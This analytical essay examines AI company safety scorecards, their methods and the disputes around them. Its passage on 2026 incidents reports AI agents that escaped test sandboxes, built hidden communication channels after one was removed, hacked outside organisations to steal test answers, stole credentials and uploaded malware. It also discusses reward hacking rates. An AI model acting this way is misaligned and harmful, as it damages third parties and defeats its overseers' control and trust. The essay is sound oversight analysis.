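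SaferAI's scorecard has different limits. Stelling and colleagues write that their criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could earn marks for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or for promising outside audits even if it then chose auditors who lacked expertise or independence.

SaferAI's criteria also don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. xAI committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Its draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

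Scores can also be too low, as when a company has strong private practices but a thin framework. Stelling and colleagues accept this because they think companies should make these commitments in public. They say outsiders can't distinguish the two cases without independent audits. California's SB 53 gives companies some reason to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but that is a small sum for the largest developers.

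### Marks for publishing

Companies earn marks for disclosure itself in the index's information-sharing domain, where Anthropic got its best grade, a B+. Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both a specification of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives them. The published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. Publishing these documents helps safety indirectly, because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with what its developer intended.

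Two of the ten indicators in that domain have a weaker link to safety. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. Z.ai's chief executive was the only one of the nine to sign that statement, and Z.ai received an F in three domains.

Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism it might have avoided by staying silent. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its outside testing relates to its internal use of models, and it admitted that outside testing finished only after staff had been using a model widely for some time. The institute then told OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use. OpenAI also said in the survey that it has no written requirement to report incidents to any outside body.

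To see how much Anthropic's lead depends on publishing, one can recalculate the July 2026 scores from the published letter grades and leave some domains out:

| Domains counted | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 0.45 |
| Without information sharing and governance | 2.25 | 1.98 | 1.83 | 0.28 |
| Without existential safety | 2.80 | 2.26 | 2.14 | 0.54 |
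| Without safety frameworks and existential safety | 2.83 | 2.25 | 2.18 | 0.58 |

Governance is excluded along with information sharing because three of governance's four indicators concern whistleblowing, where a company that publishes its policy has a clear advantage. Anthropic still comes first without the two domains, but by a smaller margin.

These figures are approximate because the institute appears to round each domain average down to a letter. The published overall scores imply that rounding cut a total of about 0.66 points from Anthropic's six domain scores and 1.08 points from OpenAI's. If those points are spread evenly across the domains, Anthropic's lead in the second row is closer to 0.2. Even in the worst case for Anthropic, where all its lost points are in the two excluded domains and all of OpenAI's are in the remaining four, the companies tie at about 2.25.

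Most of the remaining lead comes from current harms, where Anthropic got a B− and OpenAI a C. Even allowing for rounding, Anthropic's average there was at least 0.4 higher. This gap is the best evidence that Anthropic's first place reflects more than disclosure, because four of the nine indicators are sets of benchmarks from outside researchers, and a company can't improve its results on those by publishing more. But the benchmarks are easy. Reviewers compared passing them to clearing "basic functionality", and the institute calls benchmark results a floor.

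The second row still partly reflects disclosure. One risk assessment indicator, for example, covers how openly a company describes its methods for bringing out a model's full ability during tests. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would do badly on that indicator too.

Without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would average 2.80, a B− instead of a C+. The domain grades companies on their plans for AI that doesn't exist yet. The institute says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this subject, but it included the domain because researchers have called for such plans.

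### Three scorecards, one set of documents

Anthropic came first on all three main scorecards, but they aren't fully independent of one another, because the index uses material from the other two in its safety frameworks and existential safety domains. Without those two domains, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grows to 0.58, so its first place in the index doesn't depend on the shared material.

A more serious problem is that all three graders rely heavily on documents that Anthropic wrote. If a system card overstated how thoroughly the company had tested a model, it could mislead both the panel and Stein-Perlman. SaferAI doesn't count system cards, but it takes the policy at face value.

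The graders use these documents differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind about 20. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's has more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", but the company does better when graders count research and model documentation. Anthropic does well by either standard, which is some evidence that what it writes and publishes is strong overall, but much weaker evidence about what it does in private.

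### A small panel with secret grades

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that letting its seven reviewers choose their own weights makes consistent grading harder. It gives reviewers a written scale, but the wording leaves room for disagreement. In governance, a B means defined roles with "minor gaps in enforcement or transparency", while a C means basic mechanisms with "limited clarity or inconsistent application". Anthropic's weak rules for following up on whistleblowers' reports could reasonably fit either description.

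Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies, which could mean that the companies treat staff well or that nobody has dared to complain.

Anthropic's first place is fairly secure against this kind of disagreement. Suppose five people grade each domain and one of them marks Anthropic a full letter lower in all six. Its overall score would fall by 0.2, to 2.46, still ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. OpenAI would come first, by 0.02, only if a second reviewer did the same.

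The secrecy matters more to anyone interpreting a particular grade, such as Anthropic's D+ for existential safety. The institute could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming anyone.

### Open models, Chinese companies and the survey

Mistral came last in the July 2026 index and told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly keep theirs on their own servers.

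The objection is partly fair. An open developer is bound to do badly on the indicator for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, but the removal of safeguards is a danger of open models, so it seems right that this lowers its score. Most of the other indicators apply to Mistral as much as to anyone. An open developer can test for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, and testing before release matters more for a model that nobody can recall. Mistral signed the Seoul commitment to publish a framework but hasn't published one. Two Chinese companies that make open models, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each got a C− for current harms, while Mistral got an F.

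Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP he was very disappointed by Mistral's result because Europe has led on AI safety. He said the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

The institute concedes that it is hard to compare Chinese and American companies fairly. Voluntary promises are common in America, while draft rules that aren't yet in force are common in China, and it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow one or the other. Some indicators also suit Western companies better, such as whether a company has reported on its safety practices to the G7, a group of rich democracies that China doesn't belong to.

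Chinese companies get some credit for the domestic regulations summarized in the grading sheets, especially for current harms, because binding rules require security assessments and labels on AI-generated content. The regulations can't help much in risk assessment because China has no binding national rules on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all got an F in that category. Reviewers also described leaving existential safety to the government as "complete passivity".

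Not answering the survey may also lower a company's grade. In July 2026, the five companies that answered all ranked above the four that didn't. The main reason is probably that companies that take safety seriously are also more willing to answer questions about it.

Answering the survey has a small direct effect on a company's score. If a reviewer weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally and gave an A for answering and an F for not answering, answering would add 0.4 to the score for that domain and about 0.07 to the overall score. That is more than the 0.01 gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, but Mistral would still have been last with an extra 0.07. The indirect effect could be larger, because some companies, including Meta, used the survey to share details of whistleblowing policies they hadn't published.

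None of this casts doubt on Anthropic's first place, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its only close competitors, also answered the survey. But it does make "first of nine" sound more impressive than it is, because the graders had detailed records for perhaps four of the nine companies.

### The break-ins of 2026

The grades describe how companies manage safety, but people easily misread them as a verdict on the models or on everything a company does. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says the scores are "not certifications" of how models perform in use, and recommends the index for judging a supplier's governance. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, calls it a contradiction that the top-ranked company is also facing questions about a missile strike on a school. The two are compatible because the index does not certify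 companies as safe.

The obvious check on the grades is still how the companies behave, and two sets of incidents soon gave outsiders a chance to make it. On July 16, six weeks after the evidence cutoff of June 3, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and software tools, announced that an autonomous attacker had got into its systems. OpenAI admitted days later that its own models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, explains in its newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails and was testing their hacking ability in a sealed-off environment. The models broke out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

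This prompted Anthropic to investigate its own models, and it found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, stolen login credentials and uploaded malware. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a "misunderstanding" with an outside evaluator, which left the models with internet access during security tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported 19 more actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

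Some of the misconduct had already happened when the panel stopped collecting evidence, but the panel could not have marked the companies down for incidents that nobody had reported. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and OpenAI's agents had been passing each other messages and helping each other with tests since May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. The panel gave Anthropic the highest grade for current harms, a domain that now includes serious incidents, while the company itself didn't know about its breaches. Auditors with access to Anthropic's records might have found the breaches in May, but the panel could not have found them in the company's publications.

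OpenAI missed the importance of a warning on July 4, when its agents caused a service outage after gaining administrative privileges on an internal system. OpenAI revoked the privileges, fixed the system, removed the channel the agents had used to communicate and continued training. Within days the agents had built another channel, and they went on to attack Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, later found that more than 1,000 agents had escaped their isolated environments and that the attack was more severe than OpenAI had first reported. NPR reports that, according to independent researchers, OpenAI knew about further incidents and did not disclose them. If any of those incidents happened before June 3, the panel's B− for OpenAI's information sharing was too generous.

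One incident at each company is too little evidence to rank the two, although OpenAI's was larger, which fits its lower grade. Like the scorecards, incident counts depend on what companies look for and report. Anthropic found its breaches by searching its own records, and a company that never searched would have nothing to report. Developers of weaker models may also have had no incidents only because their models aren't capable of breaking out.

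The incidents are more useful for judging particular parts of the index, and they support the Future of Life Institute's warning and grades on internal use. Shortly before the attack became public, the institute had warned that companies leave the risks of using new models internally largely unassessed. It gave both Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ in existential safety, the domain that covers monitoring and controlling models in internal use.

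The incidents also point to a gap in risk assessment, which covers whether companies test their models for dangerous abilities but not whether they run the tests safely. Anthropic's breaches happened during such testing, so a company could earn marks for the activity that caused the harm. An indicator of how well companies isolate models during tests would help fill this gap.

Even if reviewers had full information, averaging the grades could hide an incident in the next edition. Reviewers might lower Anthropic's grade for current harms because of the breaches and raise its grade for information sharing because it disclosed them. If the two changes were equal, the overall score would stay the same. If only the grade for current harms fell, by 0.7, the overall score would drop from 2.66 to about 2.54, which would still have ranked first in July.

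Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a test is scored without doing the task. Three Anthropic models and two from OpenAI had the lowest reward hacking rates, between 0.7 and 9.5 per cent. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst overall. This weakens the idea that open developers get low grades only because the index doesn't suit them.

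Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest, though it also does private work for AI companies and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Its early results support the index's ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI near the top, but they don't show that such models are safe to run in large numbers. At a rate of 0.7 per cent, 1,000 attempts at a task would still produce about seven hacks, and a rate of 9.5 per cent would produce about 95.

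## What does a winning grade of C+ say about the industry?

A winning C+ means that no large AI developer does what the graders think safe development requires, and that most do far less than Anthropic. The two scorecards still in operation differ on whether Anthropic is further from that standard or from the other companies.

SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 per cent and the median company 18 per cent, which puts Anthropic 16 points above the median and 66 short of full marks. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic scored 2.66 and the median company, Z.ai, scored 0.88. Anthropic was 1.78 points above Z.ai and 1.64 below the top of the scale, an A+ at 4.3, so it was slightly closer to the top than to the median.

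Much of the disagreement comes from which companies are graded. SaferAI grades only companies that have published a safety framework. Four of the nine companies in the index have not published one, and their grades lower the median.

### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best current developer on every criterion. For each of the 65 criteria they take the highest mark that any of the twelve companies received, then combine these marks using the usual weights. Here is an invented example with three companies and three equally weighted criteria:

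| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Company C | Highest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a risk officer | 75% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| States how much risk it will accept | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Commits to outside audits | 0% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Overall | 25% | 20% | 15% | 50% |

Company A has the highest score, at 25 per cent. A company that had a risk officer like A's, a statement on risk like C's and audits like B's would score 50 per cent using only practices already in place at those companies.

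Anthropic scored 34 per cent, and would score about 51 per cent if it also made every commitment that other companies have already put in writing. No company has earned the other 49 points.

The ceiling is only a rough guide to what one company could do. It always takes the highest of twelve marks, so it is too high wherever the researchers were too generous to one company. Some of the best commitments, such as G42's on audits, also come from companies that don't build the most powerful models, and a promise is easier to make when a company has no dangerous model to apply it to.

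The table gives the figures for each dimension. The last column shows how much Anthropic's overall score would rise if it matched the ceiling in that dimension alone.

| Dimension | Median | Anthropic | Peer ceiling | Gain for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% | 6.5 points |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% | 3.3 points |
| Risk identification | 16% | 26% | 47% | 5.3 points |
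| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 21% | 28% | 1.8 points |

### Missing will and missing science

Companies could score highest in governance, where they need no scientific discovery to do better. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer is zero, and seven of the twelve companies also scored zero for internal audit. Some of them may have auditors that their frameworks don't mention, but they could easily add a paragraph about them. The most likely explanation is that most companies haven't wanted to bind themselves, since an independent officer or auditor can delay a product.

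Even the best risk analysis practices are weak. OpenAI already scores 28 per cent, the same as the ceiling, so it could gain almost nothing by copying its competitors. Going further would require working out how to turn a test result into a probability of harm, and how much a given safeguard reduces that probability. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these methods may still need to be developed. Safeguards against loss of control have the same problem, because companies mostly describe research they hope to do.

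But missing science doesn't excuse all the low marks in the technical dimensions. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. They could define those words today. Most also scored near zero for committing to look for unknown risks, although Anthropic had described a way of doing this in 2022.

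### Three explanations for the low marks

Low marks may be natural in a young field, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The first safety framework was barely two years old when they finished their study. Safety in older industries improved gradually as people learned from accidents. But AI companies may not be able to learn this way, because an engineered pandemic could be irreversible, and a model might hide its abilities during a test.

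Marks have not risen so far as the field has aged, as they should have if its youth were the main cause of the low grades. The eight companies graded in both of the last two editions of the index scored lower on average in the later one, though a stricter panel may explain the drop. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies weakened their commitments or made them less specific when they revised their frameworks, without clearly justifying the change.

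Another possibility is that aviation and nuclear power are the wrong comparison for AI. Engineers can run a jet engine until it fails and count failures per hour of flight. Nobody has comparable counts for biological attacks planned with AI, and attackers, unlike metal fatigue, adapt to safeguards. On this view, SaferAI asks for more precision than anyone can honestly provide.

That is a reasonable objection to demanding exact probabilities, but a weak one to the yardstick as a whole. Stelling and colleagues chose this yardstick because the public and others may expect the same assurance from AI as from other dangerous industries. Anthropic seems to agree at least in part, since *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that it has proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. Even on an easier yardstick that counted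 the peer ceiling as full marks, Anthropic would get only 67 per cent and the median company 35.

Max Tegmark blames competition. In a press release about the July 2026 index, quoted by Axios, he said that the companies acknowledge the great risks of superintelligence but "continue racing to build it". A company that spends three extra months on testing loses three months of sales, while most of the benefit of that testing goes to other people. So every company could want the industry to slow down and still not slow down itself.

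The companies' own offers fit this explanation. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on verifiable terms. The companies didn't say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson, apparently Anthropic's, who wants a "lawful, verifiable way to work together" on the pace of releases. The spokesperson probably said "lawful" because rivals who agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law.

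The low marks probably have several causes. Risk analysis is weak because methods are lacking, and companies are reluctant to commit to pausing because they face competition. Competition is a weaker explanation for the missing auditors, who cost little compared with a pause. Weak governance looks more like a choice that nobody has penalised.

### Does a leader pull the others up?

Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its models are among the best. He made this argument in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed the company's failings. The blogger thezvi reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

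The best evidence for Amodei's view is that eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. But governments also pushed for frameworks, and at the 2024 summit in Seoul companies promised to publish them. The idea of a framework also spread more widely than the contents of Anthropic's. The median framework earned about half of Anthropic's marks, and the weakest, from the Canadian company Cohere, earned 8 per cent.

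Amodei also lists sacrifices Anthropic made in the past year, and some of them count against his theory because competitors didn't follow. Anthropic's biology filters are strict enough to block legitimate scientists, and he says some competitors use this to advertise their own, more permissive models. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, and he believes it is still the only frontier developer to do so. Both are evidence that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage for the sake of caution.

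By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made their promises depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change, and told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Anthropic's retreat may have made it easier for the others to follow. Stelling and colleagues observe that when one company makes a commitment, its rivals find it harder to claim that the commitment is impractical. By the same logic, when the company best known for safety says it can't promise to pause alone, any rival should be able to repeat the argument. But all four companies face the same competitive pressure, and each could have retreated for its own reasons. On the evidence so far, rivals copy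 a leader's easy practices more readily than its demanding ones, which makes the race to the top least useful where the risks are greatest.

### What the law requires

American law mostly requires companies to publish what they do, while the graders also want them to meet a standard. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. They can be fined for violating their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act is also mainly a transparency law, and Illinois has its own AI law, SB 315.

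The European Union asks for more through its AI Act, which places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

A company whose framework scored 8 per cent with SaferAI could probably comply with a pure transparency law by publishing the framework and following it. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, because a company is much more likely to be caught breaking a commitment to keep successful jailbreaks below 1 per cent than a statement that it "may consider" further safeguards.

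Calvin criticizes Anthropic's separate compliance framework as weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and says the framework contains nothing binding on internal use of models. Amodei responds that the company needs both documents for flexibility.

Amodei has argued for starting with transparency laws because they produce the evidence lawmakers need to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this is too slow on his own timetable, in which very powerful AI is one or two years away. In June 2026 Amodei went further and called for governments to have the power to block model releases. But a draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have overridden much state law. According to thezvi, the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

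### Has grading changed what companies do?

Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies now answer it, after showing little or no interest at first. He chairs the institute, so he is not a neutral source, and answering a questionnaire doesn't make a model safer.

Two changes are better evidence that the index influences companies, though in both cases the company may have had other reasons. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy between two editions of the index, which grades companies on publishing such policies. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because it published a more detailed framework. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks from Meta and four other companies to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe.

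Other evidence suggests the opposite. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score in October 2024 because its commitments had become vaguer, and sixteen months later Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the index and stopped answering the survey.

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. If so, grades should matter more to Anthropic, which recruits people who worry about AI risk, than to Mistral, whose leaders play that risk down. A researcher could test the effect of grades more fairly by checking whether companies later made the improvements that SaferAI suggested and no law required. Those changes would probably result from either the grading or the companies' own plans.

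### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of public figures released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public. The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. The statement had at least 80 signatories on the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and more than 1,000 by November 24, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

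*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center for AI Safety's charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* identifies them as California and New York bills. Amodei had disputed part of the lobbying charge in October, when he wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

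Some of the signatories had helped rank Anthropic first. David Krueger was one of the seven reviewers in July, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had served on the panel until the winter 2025 edition. Tegmark, who also signed, calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The same page quotes a line about curbing Anthropic's political influence that does not appear in the published statement.

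Anthropic can be both ranked first and "most guilty" because none of the index's 37 indicators measures how fast a company advances AI. A company could have the best tests and the best whistleblowing policy of the nine and still do the most to speed up the race. The institute cites a METR report as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI has nearly doubled the pace of its development work.

The signatories therefore consider relative rank the wrong measure. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, it matters little which of the racing companies has the best safety policy, and a good reputation may even add to the danger by attracting money and talent. This is a fair warning to anyone who treats first place as proof of safety, but a less convincing argument that Anthropic is worse than its rivals. The introduction to the statement concedes that the rivals are racing too and singles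 out Anthropic for how it presents itself, so the criticism would not apply to a company that raced just as hard but made no such claims.

Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thinks the statement is vague enough for almost anyone to sign. One signatory, Guillaume Verdon, wants AI to develop as fast as possible and fears that Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on its competitors, so his signature is not evidence that Anthropic is careless. Nathan Lambert, who campaigns for open models, agreed that Anthropic seeks power but found the statement too strong to sign. The number of signatures may also understate support for the statement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says several safety groups agreed with it privately but feared losing funding or their relationship with Anthropic.

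Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The nearest thing to a defence is Amodei's October reply to Calvin, in which he admitted some mistakes but said he was proud of the company's overall record. In late November, responding to an Axios article on a related dispute, he wrote that "we may want limits" on self-improving AI, but did not say where they should be. He added that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.
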